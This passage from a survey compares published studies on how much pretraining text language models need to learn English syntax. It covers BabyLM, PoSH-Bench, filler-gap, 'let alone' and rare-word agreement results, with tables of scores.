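The MiniBERTas, a set of 12 transformers, allow a similar comparison for the newer design. Alex Warstadt and colleagues trained them on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words from Wikipedia and self-published books. At each size they tried many training settings and released the three models that best predicted unseen text. The models follow the design of RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, and have 125 million parameters, except those trained on 1 million words, which have 45 million.

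*When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020) tested the MiniBERTas on BLiMP. Bazin and colleagues report the scores as 59% for a million words, 73% for 10 million and 80% for 100 million. The first tenfold increase added 14 points, some of which may come from the larger network, and the second added 7. Both teams conclude that much of the learning happens below 10 million words.

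The results are less regular on other tests. In *How much pretraining data do language models need to learn syntax?*, Pérez-Mayos, Ballesteros and Wanner (2021) evaluated the same 12 models on SyntaxGym, a collection of tests based on surprisal. In one test, a full stop should be more surprising after "Because the students did not like the material" than after the same words without "because", since the main clause is still missing. The models trained on a billion words scored highest in only three of the six groups of tests. In the group that includes the "because" sentences, they did worse than the models trained on 10 million and 100 million words.

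Models trained on the same amount of text also differed widely. Two of the 100-million-word models were 15 points apart on average, and the better of them beat all three billion-word models. If a study trains only one model at each corpus size, a rise or fall in scores could easily come from the training settings.

The benefit of more training text was clearer when the tests put extra phrases between the words that depend on each other. These phrases lowered every model's scores, but affected the billion-word models least. This somewhat supports the data-size explanation, because long-distance dependencies are among the cases where small-corpus models struggle. However, the test was slightly unnatural for RoBERTa, which normally sees the words on both sides of a gap. Pérez-Mayos and colleagues hid all the later words, but the input still showed how many tokens were left in the sentence.

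The kind of text can determine whether test scores rise or fall as the corpus grows. In *Subject-verb agreement with Seq2Seq transformers* (2023), Wilson, Zhou and Frank compared 13 versions of T5, a transformer that turns one text into another. Each had 63 million parameters and was trained on 1 million to 1 billion words. Some were trained on simple English (CHILDES or the Simple English Wikipedia) and others on standard English (the ordinary Wikipedia or web pages). The team then trained every model to put past-tense sentences into the present. The examples had no noun between subject and verb, so they fit both the hierarchical rule and the nearest-noun heuristic. The test sentences had distractor nouns in that position, as in "The student near the deans liked the professor".

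Overall, models trained on more text made fewer errors. For simple English, though, more text led to more errors when the subject was singular and the noun just before the verb was plural, while errors with plural subjects fell. Growing reliance on the nearest noun cannot alone explain this pattern, because it would also have raised errors when the subject was plural and the nearest noun was singular. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the models may have overfitted to simple sentences, but the finding rests on only five models.

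Comparing the T5 models with people is more informative about heuristics. After a phrase such as "the helicopter for the flights over the canyon", people tend to choose a plural verb by mistake more often than after "the helicopter for the flight over the canyons". The misleading noun "flights" is farther from the verb in word order but closer to it in the phrase structure. The T5 models instead made more errors when the misleading noun was right before the verb. All 32 models in the wider study showed this pattern, and the difference was statistically significant in 30 of them. Nineteen of the 32 were trained on a web corpus of about 156 billion tokens. Many of the test sentences allowed two readings of which noun the last phrase modified, so the comparison is not exact. Still, even a corpus over a thousand times the BabyLM limit did not remove the influence of word order.

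### BabyLM scores since 2023

The BabyLM challenge has produced many more models trained on 10 million and 100 million words. Bazin and colleagues collected BLiMP scores for the winners of the first three rounds and some other models. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures.

| Model | 10 million words | 100 million words | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, a baseline | 66% | 75% | 26% |
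| MiniBERTas, not part of the challenge | 73% | 80% | 26% |
| ELC-BERT, 2023 winner | 80% | 85% | 25% |
| GPT-BERT, 2024 winner | 81% | 86% | 26% |
| Two different winners, 2025 | 71% | 77% | |

The retrospective gives two scores for GPT-BERT at 10 million words, 81% in the main text and 71% in a table. The 81% figure is probably right, because Bazin and colleagues call this model the best on BLiMP, and 71% would put it well below ELC-BERT. For ELC-BERT at 100 million words, another source gives 86% instead of 85%.

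Training on ten times as much text removed about a quarter of the errors in each of the four designs. At 10 million words, GPT-BERT scored 15 points higher than GPT-2, and ELC-BERT scored higher than GPT-2 did with 100 million. A model's design and training method can therefore affect the average score more than a tenfold increase in text, which favours the explanation based on capacity and inductive bias.

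The comparison has several weaknesses. GPT-BERT took only a third of its training text from the BabyLM corpus and the rest from educational web pages and a synthetic collection. ELC-BERT and GPT-BERT were also trained to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides, whereas GPT-2 predicts each word from only the words before it. Van Schijndel and colleagues suspected that agreement becomes much easier when a model can use the verb's distance from the end of the sentence.

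The winners' scores do not rise from year to year. The 2025 round introduced a ten-epoch limit, which may explain part of the drop. GPT-BERT's 86% at 100 million words is close to the 88.6% agreement of individual human judges, but a model with this average could still fail completely on several of the 67 paradigms.

### Individual curves behind the average

Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2024), in *Fifty shapes of BLiMP*, tracked each paradigm separately. They trained four small Llama-style models on BabyLM text, combining 3 or 11 million parameters with 10 or 100 million words. They tested each model 19 times during a single epoch, with ten of those tests in the first tenth of the epoch. They compared these models with six from the public Pythia series, which have 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters and were all trained on 300 billion tokens.

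The smallest Llama model scored 64% on BLiMP. Training on ten times as much text raised the score to 67%, as did using about four times as many parameters. Doing both raised it to 71%. The 14-million-parameter Pythia model scored only 65%, although it was trained on roughly 30,000 times as much text as the 11-million-parameter model that scored 67% after training on 10 million words. Bunzeck and Zarrieß suggest that the BabyLM text may be of higher quality. Alternatively, the Pythia model may be too small to make use of so much text.

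The larger Pythia models show that the steady rate of improvement in the BabyLM table cannot continue indefinitely. If every tenfold increase in training data removed a quarter of GPT-2's errors, its score would pass 90% by 300 billion tokens, but the three largest Pythia models all stopped at 82%.

The team sorted the learning curves by shape.

| Shape of the curve over one epoch | Llama models | Pythia models |
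|---|---|---|
| Fast early rise, then level | 33% | 46% |
| Level from the start | 15% | 15% |
| No progress at first, then a sudden rise | 12% | 13% |
| Dip, then recovery | 12% | 4% |
| Lasting decline or no stable level | 27% | 22% |

Only a third of the small models' curves had the shape that averages suggest. On some paradigms, accuracy ended far below 50%, meaning the models usually preferred the ungrammatical sentences. On others, accuracy fell after a good start. In one that tests whether "only" permits words such as "ever", it peaked in the first tenth of training.

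Within some phenomena, including subject-verb agreement and filler-gap dependencies, one paradigm improved while another deteriorated, with nearly mirror-image curves. A model learning a heuristic would produce this pattern. Suppose a model starts at 50% accuracy on each of ten agreement paradigms, and the nearest-noun heuristic gives the right verb in nine of them and the wrong one in the tenth. As the model learns the heuristic, its accuracy rises to 100% on the nine and falls to zero on the tenth. Its average rises from 50% to 90%, which does not distinguish it from a model that has learned most of the hierarchical rule. Bunzeck and Zarrieß similarly suggest that models pick up features that help with some paradigms and hurt with others, but they did not identify the features.

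A flat curve can also be misleading when scores are high. In one paradigm, models scored almost perfectly from the beginning. Its grammatical sentences contain a word such as "her", and its ungrammatical ones contain a word such as "herself". In a large web corpus, "her" is about 27 times as common as "herself", so a model that used only word frequencies would pass.

### Why a curve does not identify the cause

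Even a separate curve for each paradigm cannot show whether a score rises because the corpus has more text or because it has more disambiguating sentences. Researchers also often pair a larger corpus with a larger network and more training steps, and either change could raise the score.

A flat curve is just as ambiguous, because it is consistent with all four explanations for the failures. A curve that is flat up to 100 million words also may not stay flat up to a billion. To separate the effect of the amount of text from the effect of the evidence in it, researchers have to add or remove particular sentences while keeping the corpus the same size.

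### PoSH-Bench: corpora with and without direct evidence

PoSH-Bench, by Yang and colleagues, is a set of corpora and tests built around the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. Its child-oriented corpora contain 10, 30, 50 and 100 million words. About three quarters of the text in the three smallest is transcribed speech, including film subtitles, and the rest comes from simple stories, books and the Simple English Wikipedia. Yang and colleagues also prepared Wikipedia corpora of the same sizes.

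For each of the three smaller corpus sizes, the researchers made two versions with the same number of sentences. In one, they tried to remove direct evidence for two of the rules. For question formation, they removed questions whose subject contains a relative clause, such as "Is the boy who is in the corner smiling?" For reflexives, they removed sentences in which at least two nouns or pronouns come before the reflexive. They then checked 1,000 of the remaining candidate questions and found none that distinguished the two auxiliary rules, but six of 1,000 remaining sentences with reflexives still provided evidence. The other version includes direct evidence at about its natural frequency, 0.2% of sentences for questions and 0.07% for reflexives.

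The tests consist of 4,500 minimal pairs in nine types, all made from words common in both kinds of text. They cover questions, islands, reflexives (which linguists call binding) and the contraction "wanna". "When do you wanna go?" is grammatical, but "Who do you wanna go?" is not, because "who" would be the subject of "go". The models use the GPT-2 architecture, and the scores are averages of three training runs.

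| Phenomenon | Training text | 10 million words | 30 million | 50 million | 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | Child-oriented | 69.8% | 78.8% | 76.4% | 79.5% |
| | Direct evidence removed | 72.0% | 71.8% | 72.8% | |
| | Wikipedia | 66.8% | 77.2% | 75.4% | 76.2% |
| Reflexives | Child-oriented | 55.3% | 59.7% | 61.8% | 73.1% |
| | Direct evidence removed | 55.0% | 60.8% | 66.6% | |
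| | Wikipedia | 47.6% | 64.1% | 63.3% | 62.4% |
| Question formation | Child-oriented | 53.9% | 53.6% | 53.8% | 50.9% |
| | Direct evidence removed | 53.7% | 54.6% | 53.6% | |
| | Wikipedia | 61.8% | 61.1% | 59.6% | 61.5% |
| "Wanna" | Child-oriented | 68.0% | 66.0% | 75.4% | 92.8% |
| | Direct evidence removed | 80.0% | 68.3% | 84.2% | |
| | Wikipedia | 20.7% | 31.7% | 31.5% | 41.2% |

With child-oriented training text, scores on islands and reflexives improve between 10 million and 100 million words, while scores on question formation stay near chance throughout. But model size and the composition of the text also change. The 10-million-word models have four layers and about 30 million parameters, while the others have 12 layers and about 110 million. Yang and colleagues chose the smaller network because it predicted unseen text best at that corpus size. The composition changes at 100 million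 words, where stories, books and encyclopedia articles make up 62% of the text.

The network and the mix of text both stay nearly constant only when the corpus grows from 30 million to 50 million words. Over that step, in the version with direct evidence, the reflexives score rises by two points and the islands score falls by two, both within the usual variation between training runs. With the direct evidence removed, the reflexives score rises by six points.

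### Which pairs improve

The averages for islands and reflexives combine very different results. These are the scores on child-oriented text that includes direct evidence.

| Type of pair | 10 million words | 30 million | 50 million | 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjunct islands | 68.7% | 83.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Islands in complex noun phrases | 51.8% | 65.9% | 56.1% | 63.9% |
| Islands in "whether" and "who" clauses | 88.7% | 86.9% | 84.2% | 81.9% |
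| Reflexives: locality | 63.3% | 79.7% | 82.2% | 91.5% |
| Reflexives: c-command | 47.3% | 39.7% | 41.4% | 54.8% |

Scores on adjunct islands improve with each increase in corpus size, and do so almost identically when the training data lacks direct evidence for the other rules. Scores for "whether" and "who" clauses start high and decline. Many of these pairs contrast "What did the girl see that he likes?" with the same question containing "whether" instead of "that". Because "that" is much more common, a model that has learned little about islands might still score the correct sentence higher, which may partly explain the high score at 10 million words.

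For reflexives, nearly all of the improvement is in the pairs that test locality, the requirement that the antecedent be in the same clause. A typical pair contrasts "The girl said that the boy likes himself" with the same sentence ending in "herself". A model can get this pair right by choosing the nearest noun as the antecedent. The c-command pairs are harder. In some, such as "The girl said that Anna's brother likes himself", the nearest noun is still the right antecedent, but in others, such as "The girl said that the boy who saw the woman likes himself", the nearest noun is "woman" and the right antecedent is "boy".

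If the two forms are equally common in the test, a model that always matched the reflexive to the nearest noun would score 100% on ordinary locality pairs and 50% on c-command pairs. The scores at 100 million words are close to that, at 92% and 55%, so the model may have used the extra text to learn this heuristic better. Separate scores for the two forms would test this. At 30 million and 50 million words, the c-command scores are well below 50%, so the model may also have used another heuristic, such as matching the gender of most of the nouns. That heuristic would fail on every c-command pair, because two of the three nouns have the gender of the wrong reflexive.

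### What direct evidence contributed

Questions that distinguish the auxiliary rules make up 0.2% of sentences, or about 2,800 in the 10-million-word corpus and about 13,000 in the 50-million-word corpus. Both counts are far above the 100 that an ideal learner needed in the earlier illustration. Scores with and without these questions differed by no more than about a point, so a shortage of them is unlikely to explain the failure.

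Models trained on Wikipedia scored about 60% on question formation at every corpus size, six to eleven points higher than models trained on child-oriented text. Wikipedia's sentences are about three times as long, and their denser syntax may help.

Direct evidence had a weak effect overall, but it may matter more for islands in complex noun phrases. The grammatical sentences in these pairs, such as "What did Ruth who helped the girl like?", are questions whose subject contains a relative clause, which the filter removed. Models trained without such questions scored about 49% at both 30 million and 50 million words, while those trained with them scored 66% and 56%. Scores varied by many points between training runs, so this difference is only suggestive, but it fits the text-composition explanation.

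Yang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all the results and found a small but reliable benefit from larger corpora, and slightly better overall scores when the direct evidence was missing. They attribute the second result to "wanna", because the filter removed many ordinary questions and left those with "wanna" as a larger share of the rest. The two sentences in a "wanna" pair differ only in the question word, so the frequency of words such as "who" and "when" could also affect these scores. That might help explain why models trained on Wikipedia did worse than chance.

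### Comparison with children

Yang and colleagues compared their results with published experiments on children. Children's accuracy on questions rose from 38% at about three to four and a half years old to 80% by age five. Their accuracy on reflexives rose from 58% at four to 89% at six, and on islands in complex noun phrases from 55% at three to 93% at five. The models trained on 100 million words of child-oriented text, more than a five-year-old is likely to have heard, reached 51% on questions, 73% on reflexives and 64% on islands.

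Adjunct islands go against this pattern. Children scored 67% at age three and 78% at four, and the models passed 80% with 30 million words. The percentages are not directly comparable, because the children had to produce sentences or act them out, while the models only had to rank two sentences and would score 50% by guessing. The more telling difference is that children improved greatly at forming questions within about two years, while the models made no progress with ten times as much text.

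### Three added biases

If the networks have the wrong inductive bias, changing it might help where more text did not. Yang and colleagues tried three changes, all with the four-layer network and 10 million words of text without the direct evidence:

- They first trained the network on strings of matched brackets, which contain nested dependencies but no words, and then on English.
- They used a program to work out which words in each sentence depend on which, and trained the network's attention to follow these links.
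- They made distant words harder to attend to at the start of training and relaxed this gradually, in imitation of a child's growing working memory.

The third method subtracts a penalty from each attention score before the softmax. In epoch t, the penalty for a word d positions back is 0.6ᵗ · d. A word ten positions back has a penalty of 6 when t = 1, which multiplies its weight relative to the current word by about 0.0025. By t = 10, its penalty is 0.06, which has little effect.

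Training attention on the dependency links gave the best results on BLiMP and two similar tests, and the working-memory method came second. On PoSH-Bench the differences were small, and the dependency method had the lowest overall score even though it helped most with reflexives. Training on brackets helped with question formation. A bias can therefore raise the average on a broad grammar test without helping with the constructions that are hardest for models trained on small corpora. All of these models trained on 10 million words, so one of the biases might still allow a network to learn more from a larger corpus.

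## Small-corpus models against large pretrained models on hard constructions

PoSH-Bench and the BabyLM results stop at 100 million words, which leaves open whether far more text would correct the remaining errors. Comparing small-corpus models with large pretrained models is one way to find out. If the small model relies on a heuristic where the large one has learned the rule, they should score about the same on easy items and far apart on hard ones. Suppose they get these results on the same test:

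| | Easy items | Hard items |
|---|---|---|
| Small-corpus model | 96% | 60% |
| Large pretrained model | 99% | 90% |
| Difference | 3 points | 30 points |

The accuracy gap between the small-corpus model and the large one grows from 3 points on the easy items to 30 on the hard items, as the data-size explanation predicts. But the large model makes a quarter as many errors as the small one on both the easy and hard items, so it could be better at everything, with little room left to improve on the easy items. A small-corpus score far below 50% on the hard items would be better evidence of a heuristic.

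### What else differs between the models

A clear difference on hard items might be due to something other than the amount of training text. The large model usually has more parameters and is trained on a different kind of text. A test word may be common in one model's training text and nearly absent from the other's, and the two models' tokenizers may split it differently. Small-corpus models also tend to be trained for more passes over their text.

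To isolate the effect of the amount of text, researchers could draw nested samples of 10 million, 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion words from a single collection. They would train the same network, with the same tokenizer, on each sample and test it only on words that are common in the smallest one. They would need one series of runs with equal passes over each sample, which gives the larger samples more training steps, and another with equal steps, which repeats the smaller samples more often. If the gap on hard items widened in both series, the amount of distinct text would be the likely cause. Repeating both series with a smaller and a larger network would show whether capacity limits the result.

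This design would still not separate the effect of the amount of text from the effect of the number of disambiguating sentences. To do that, the researchers would also have to remove some of those sentences from the larger samples until every sample contained the same number. None of the published comparisons does this.

### Measuring the link between a filler and a gap

Chang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, kept the network constant. They trained the smallest GPT-2 design from scratch on BabyLM corpora of 10 million and 100 million words, and compared the results with OpenAI's own GPT-2, which trained on 40 GB of web text. Their test of filler-gap dependencies uses four versions of each sentence:

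| | Object present | Object missing (gap) |
|---|---|---|
| No filler | "I know that the lion devoured a gazelle at sunrise" (grammatical) | "I know that the lion devoured at sunrise" (ungrammatical) |
| Filler | "I know what the lion devoured a gazelle at sunrise" (ungrammatical) | "I know what the lion devoured at sunrise" (grammatical) |

If a model has linked fillers with gaps, "what" should raise the surprisal of "a gazelle", because the filler already serves as the object. It should also lower the surprisal of "at sunrise" straight after "devoured". The licensing score combines the two effects:

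licensing score = [S(filler, object) − S(no filler, object)] − [S(filler, gap) − S(no filler, gap)]

S is the surprisal at the object, or just after the gap if there is no object. Each pair of brackets compares the same words in the same position, so the frequency of "gazelle" cancels out, and a model that ignores the filler scores zero.

In OpenAI's GPT-2, the filler raised surprisal at the object by 2.60 bits on average and lowered it after the gap by 2.42 bits. The score is therefore 2.60 − (−2.42) = 5.02 bits. The same calculation for all three models, from the effects that Chang and colleagues report, gives:

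| Training text | Filler's effect at the object (bits) | Filler's effect after the gap (bits) | Licensing score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million words | +0.33 | +0.02 | 0.31 |
| 100 million words | +0.86 | −0.58 | 1.44 |
| 40 GB | +2.60 | −2.42 | 5.02 |

The model trained on 10 million words learned at most half of the dependency. A filler made an object slightly less expected but did not make a gap more expected. In the largest model, a filler made the words after a gap about five times as probable.

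Gaps after a preposition are harder, as in "who the intern forwarded an important email to", where another object comes between the verb and the gap. The scores for these sentences are 0.08, 0.36 and 2.86 bits. Whether the small-corpus models fall further behind here depends on the measure. The difference between the 100-million-word model and OpenAI's GPT-2 shrinks from 3.6 bits to 2.5, but the smaller model's score falls from 29% of GPT-2's to 13%.

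### The same network on three amounts of text

Chang and colleagues used regression to test whether each model's licensing behaviour was statistically significant, both at the critical words and averaged over the whole embedded clause. By this test, the 10-million-word model had not learned the dependency in any construction. The 100-million-word model had learned it for object gaps, even when a relative clause came before the verb, but not for gaps after a preposition. OpenAI's GPT-2 had learned both, although a longer relative clause weakened the link for object gaps in the whole-clause measure.

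A filler cannot belong to a gap inside an island, so islands should cancel the link between the two. The 100-million-word model showed this effect for "whether" clauses in the whole-clause measure, but it still predicted gaps in adjunct clauses, where the grammar forbids them. OpenAI's GPT-2 showed the effect for "whether" clauses and most of the adjunct islands. Neither model gave significantly higher surprisal to sentences with one filler and two gaps, such as "James realized what chased through the yard".

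Results on two additional tests were less orderly. The first requires only that the ungrammatical versions have higher surprisal than the grammatical ones. The 10-million-word model passed this for two of the five sets of sentences, the 100-million-word model for three, and OpenAI's GPT-2 for all five. The second, the flip test, requires a filler to raise surprisal at an object and lower it after a gap. OpenAI's GPT-2 failed this for gaps after a preposition and for adjunct islands in the whole-clause measure, so even training on 40 GB of text did not produce consistent knowledge of the dependency.

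The results broadly favour the data-size explanation, because the three models have the same design and about the same number of parameters. However, each set had only 20 items, so a non-significant result does not prove that a model learned nothing. For example, a filler lowered surprisal after a gap by 0.58 bits in the ordinary 100-million-word model and by 0.81 bits in BabbleGPT, a BabyLM entrant trained on 100 million words converted into speech sounds, but only the 0.58-bit effect was significant.

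The models probably didn't fail because they made too few passes over the text. Chang and her co-authors originally stopped training when predictions of unseen text no longer improved, which took nine or ten epochs on the 10-million-word corpus and five or six on the 100-million-word corpus. When they continued to 15 and 20 epochs, the model trained on the smaller corpus still learned none of the constructions, as measured by the main test, and the model trained on the larger one lost some of what it had learned. Genre and vocabulary remain possible causes, because BabyLM text is mostly language for children and each model had its own tokenizer.

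The team also added 100 sentences with adjunct clauses to each corpus and retrained the models. The 100-million-word model passed the flip test at the critical words and respected both kinds of adjunct island there, but it still failed the main test. Chang and colleagues take the remaining failures as support for the view that children have an innate bias these models lack. The experiment is too weak to support that conclusion. The corpora already contained 4,145 and 20,115 adjunct clauses, so the additions increased these counts by only 2.4% and 0.5%. None of the new sentences contained a filler or a gap, so they provided little direct evidence about where gaps may occur.

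### Constructions that large models also fail

A second gap can make an otherwise impossible gap acceptable. "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy you soon" is ungrammatical, because the gap after "talking to" is inside the subject, which is an island. Removing "you" creates another gap after "annoy" and makes the sentence grammatical. Linguists call the gap inside the island a parasitic gap. Across-the-board movement is similar, but the gaps are in two coordinated phrases, as in "I know who John met recently and is going to annoy soon".

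These constructions are hard because they require a second gap. A model that predicts exactly one gap for each filler would treat the dependency as complete after "talking to" and assign a higher probability to "annoy you".

Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, tested seven models on parasitic gaps and across-the-board movement. Two were trained on 8.6 million tokens of speech to children and two on 90 million tokens of Wikipedia. The others were GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-J, trained on about 8 billion, 114 billion and 402 billion tokens. In a simple example, all seven correctly preferred "yesterday" to "Mary" after "I know who you talked with". On the first example of each harder construction, all seven preferred the ungrammatical continuation.

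To rule out the possibility that the results depended on the wording of particular sentences, the researchers generated 8,064 sets of sentences with parasitic gaps and 6,624 with across-the-board movement. GPT-3 did best on these minimal pairs by a large margin, scoring 40.9% on parasitic gaps and 71.6% on across-the-board movement. Its score on parasitic gaps was still below chance, even though it was trained on more than 1,000 times as much text as the Wikipedia models.

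The low score might reflect a general preference for giving "annoy" an object. Lan and colleagues therefore compared the results with sentences that had no filler, to see whether the filler changed this preference. They still found no evidence that the models had a reasonable approximation of the rule.

One of the models improved considerably when Lan and his co-authors retrained it on text enriched with parasitic gaps and across-the-board movement. The network could therefore learn more about these constructions than it had from ordinary text, which favours the text-composition explanation. Lan and his co-authors tentatively draw a similar conclusion and add that children must have a bias that makes up for the missing evidence. The retrained model may, however, have learned a pattern specific to these sentence types without connecting it to other filler-gap dependencies.

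Later models seem to do much better. In *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models*, Johnsen (2025) asked GPT-4 and a Llama 3 model with 405 billion parameters to rate sentences from 1 to 5. GPT-4 was nearly perfect on English parasitic gaps. On across-the-board movement, it matched the expected ratings for 83% of English items but only 29% of Norwegian ones. The study used 80 sets of sentences across two languages and three constructions. Its method section classes sentences like "Which organization did you donate money to because you believed in it?" as ungrammatical, but its results section classes them as acceptable. The improvement over GPT-3 may also come partly from asking the model for ratings instead of comparing probabilities.

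### Hard constructions that small corpora can teach

Models can learn some constructions that look just as difficult without billions of words of training data. In *BabyLM's First Constructions*, Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain (2025) tested eight models from the 2024 BabyLM challenge and compared them with BERT and RoBERTa. Their basic measure is the probability that a model gives to a hidden word in a sentence, based on the text on both sides of it.

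One test compares two constructions that look alike. In "It was so big that it fell over", the "that" clause describes a result, and the sentence is ungrammatical without "so". In "I was so certain that I saw you", "so" is optional. A model that distinguishes the two should give the hidden "so" a higher probability in the first sentence than in the second.

Another test uses sentences with more than one "that", such as "I was so happy that I won that I smiled". The second "that" belongs with "so" because it introduces the result, although the first is closer. The researchers hid "so" and measured how much the model's prediction changed when they also hid each "that". A model that always linked "so" with the nearest "that" would fail on sentences like this one.

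The table shows results for GPT-BERT, which won the 2024 challenge, and for the larger version of RoBERTa, which was trained on roughly 30 billion words.

| Test | GPT-BERT, 10 million words | GPT-BERT, 100 million words | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguishing the two uses of "so … that" (chance is 50) | 85 | 94 | 99 |
| Linking "so" with the right "that" | 87% | 94% | 100% |
| Probability of "alone" in "let alone" | 53% | 94% | 100% |
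| Probability of "less" in "much less" | 3% | 52% | 99% |
| Probability of the repeated noun in phrases like "day upon day" | 18% | 81% | 94% |
| Distinguishing idioms from literal uses (chance is 50) | 42 | 55 | 69 |

The 87% score for linking "so" with the right "that" is evidence against the idea that a model trained on only 10 million words must rely on word order. The test was probably small, since every percentage Rozner and colleagues report for it corresponds to a whole number of sentences out of 31. The result for repeated nouns is also impressive, because it covers only phrases absent from the 100-million-word model's training text.

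GPT-BERT scored higher on every test when trained on more text, but the amount of text does not explain all the differences between models. Another BabyLM entrant, trained on 100 million words, scored 47 on distinguishing the two uses of "so … that", while GPT-BERT scored 85 after training on 10 million. The models differ in design and training method as well as text. They also see the words after the hidden word, which makes the task easier than predicting the next word.

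The contrast between "let alone" and "much less" suggests that the type of evidence matters. The two expressions are interchangeable in sentences such as "He has not been put on trial, much less found guilty". In the training text of the larger GPT-BERT, "much less" occurs 765 times and "let alone" 439 times. But Rozner et al. estimate that only about 100 of the uses of "much less" belong to this construction, as most are comparisons such as "John worked much less than Mary". Nearly all the uses of "let alone" belong to it. The model learned "let alone", which occurs less often overall but has more relevant examples, as the text-composition explanation predicts.

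### Form without meaning

A model can learn that "alone" follows "let" without learning how to use the expression. *Unpacking Let Alone* (Scivetti, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025) tested three restrictions on its form. "Let alone" needs a negative context, cannot join two full clauses, and cannot appear in a sentence such as "It is the red sunglasses let alone the black sunglasses that I couldn't afford". "And" has none of these restrictions, so the researchers measured how much breaking each one lowered a sentence's score with "let alone", compared with the same change in a sentence with "and". The score adjusts for sentence length and word frequency.

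A transformer with 97 million parameters was trained on the 100-million-word BabyLM corpus, where "let alone" occurs fewer than 300 times. It scored 99% on the need for negation, 88% on full clauses and 97% on the sentences with "it is". Chance was 25%, because a model had to get each item right with the colours in both orders.

The scores stayed at 92% or higher when Scivetti and colleagues removed all 2,312 sentences containing "let alone" or one of three similar expressions and retrained the model, so other sentences must have provided enough evidence. When they removed every sentence containing the word "alone", the scores for full clauses and "it is" sentences fell to 0% and 5%. The model may therefore have passed by learning which words usually follow "alone" rather than a rule about "let alone". Even a model trained on text without "let" or "alone" scored 63% on the need for negation,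 which they attribute to some other heuristic.

The same model did very poorly on meaning, getting only 4.9% of the items right. "I couldn't afford the red sunglasses let alone the black sunglasses" implies that the black ones cost more, so the model should give a higher probability to a following sentence that says so than to one that says the opposite. A model whose choice depended on the colours or their order would get one order right and the other wrong, which could explain a score so far below 25%. GPT-4.1 scored 94%, but it answered a multiple-choice question about the text and was instructed to consider the meaning of "let alone".

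*Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026), a larger study by an overlapping team, helps separate the effect of the amount of training text from that of model size. It tested 36 models on "let alone", "much less", "not to mention" and "never mind", and replaced the colours with adjectives that form a natural scale. After "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one", a model should find it more likely that the tiny rock is easier to lift than that the huge one is. World knowledge also favours this answer, so the test measures whether "let alone" strengthens the preference more than "or" does.

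The table shows averages for the four expressions in some of the next-word prediction models. Chance is 50%. The Ettin models all trained on about 2 trillion tokens, and the Pythia models all trained on the same text as each other.

| Model | Parameters | Form | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 125 million | 98% | 51% |
| Ettin | 68 million | 96% | 44% |
| Ettin | 150 million | 97% | 50% |
| Ettin | 400 million | 98% | 84% |
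| Ettin | 1 billion | 91% | 92% |
| Pythia | 160 million | 98% | 36% |
| Pythia | 410 million | 99% | 52% |
| Pythia | 12 billion | 96% | 97% |

Even the smallest models do well on form, but success on meaning mostly appears above about 400 million parameters. The smallest Ettin model scored below chance on meaning after training on 2 trillion tokens. The OPT model, which is almost the same network as the one Scivetti's team trained on 100 million words, was still at chance on meaning after about 180 billion tokens. More text alone is therefore unlikely to have fixed their model's failure on meaning.

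Scivetti and colleagues ran a regression that included both the number of parameters and the amount of training text, and only the number of parameters had a significant effect. Their figures for training text look unreliable. They list 160 billion tokens for both GPT-2 and RoBERTa, whereas Lan and colleagues put GPT-2's corpus at 8 billion tokens and Rozner and colleagues put RoBERTa's at about 30 billion words. Errors of this size could hide an effect of training text. Scivetti and colleagues also tracked the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model during training. Its scores on form peaked early and its scores on meaning rose much later, so even a large model may need a lot of text to learn what these constructions mean.

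They also report that models trained on about as many words as a child encounters failed every test of meaning, but all 36 models they list were trained on at least 3 billion tokens. The main evidence on models of BabyLM size is the earlier experiment with sunglasses and similar objects. Neither study suggests that models of this size need more text to pass the tests of form.

### The same rule with rare words

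Rare words can also make a sentence difficult, even if its structure is common. Someone who knows the agreement rule can apply it to an unfamiliar noun. In *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021) asked whether BERT does the same. They trained several BERT models from scratch to isolate how a verb's absolute and relative frequency affected the models' agreement predictions.

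Liu and Kim (2026), in *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap*, extended this question to other constructions. They compared a 124-million-parameter GPT-2, trained on 50 million words of child-directed speech, dialogue, stories and subtitles, with GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 GB of web text. They sorted minimal pairs from BLiMP and two other collections by the average frequency of their content words, classing a pair as common if that average was over 10,000 occurrences and rare if it was under 1,000.

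| Construction | Small model, common words | Small model, rare words | GPT-2 XL, common words | GPT-2 XL, rare words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | 91% | 60% | 96% | 71% |
| Questions with a displaced question word | 92% | 61% | 93% | 69% |
| Agreement across a relative clause | 88% | 48% | 89% | 41% |

Both models lost between 24 and 48 points on rare words, but Liu and Kim warn against comparing the same frequency band across the two models. A word that occurs 1,000 times in 50 million words has a frequency of 20 per million. In a corpus of 8 billion tokens, the same count is about 0.1 per million. The rare words for GPT-2 XL may therefore be much rarer, relative to its corpus, than those for the small model.

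Neither model applies these rules equally well to all words, and a much larger corpus does not remove the problem. Some of the drop on rare-word pairs could have another cause, because the three collections contain different types of sentences and the rare-word pairs may be harder in other ways.

Liu and Kim then gave each model access to stored examples from training text. At each word, a search retrieved the 16 most similar stored contexts and the words that had followed them. The final prediction weighted these examples at 25% and the model's own prediction at 75%. On agreement across a relative clause with rare words, accuracy rose from 48% to 65% for the small model and from 41% to 70% for GPT-2 XL. Scores with common words changed much less overall.

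Retrieval helped mainly when the stored sentences contained the same construction. Sentences that were only similar in meaning mostly did not help. The small model retrieved few sentences with the same construction. For relative clauses with rare words, only 15% of the sentences it retrieved contained a relative clause, compared with 70% for GPT-2 XL.

This gives some support to two explanations. The small corpus offered fewer useful examples, as the text-composition explanation would predict. But stored text improved the predictions without further training, so the networks had not fully used the evidence available to them, which suggests a limitation in how they learn.

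### Plausibility in nested clauses

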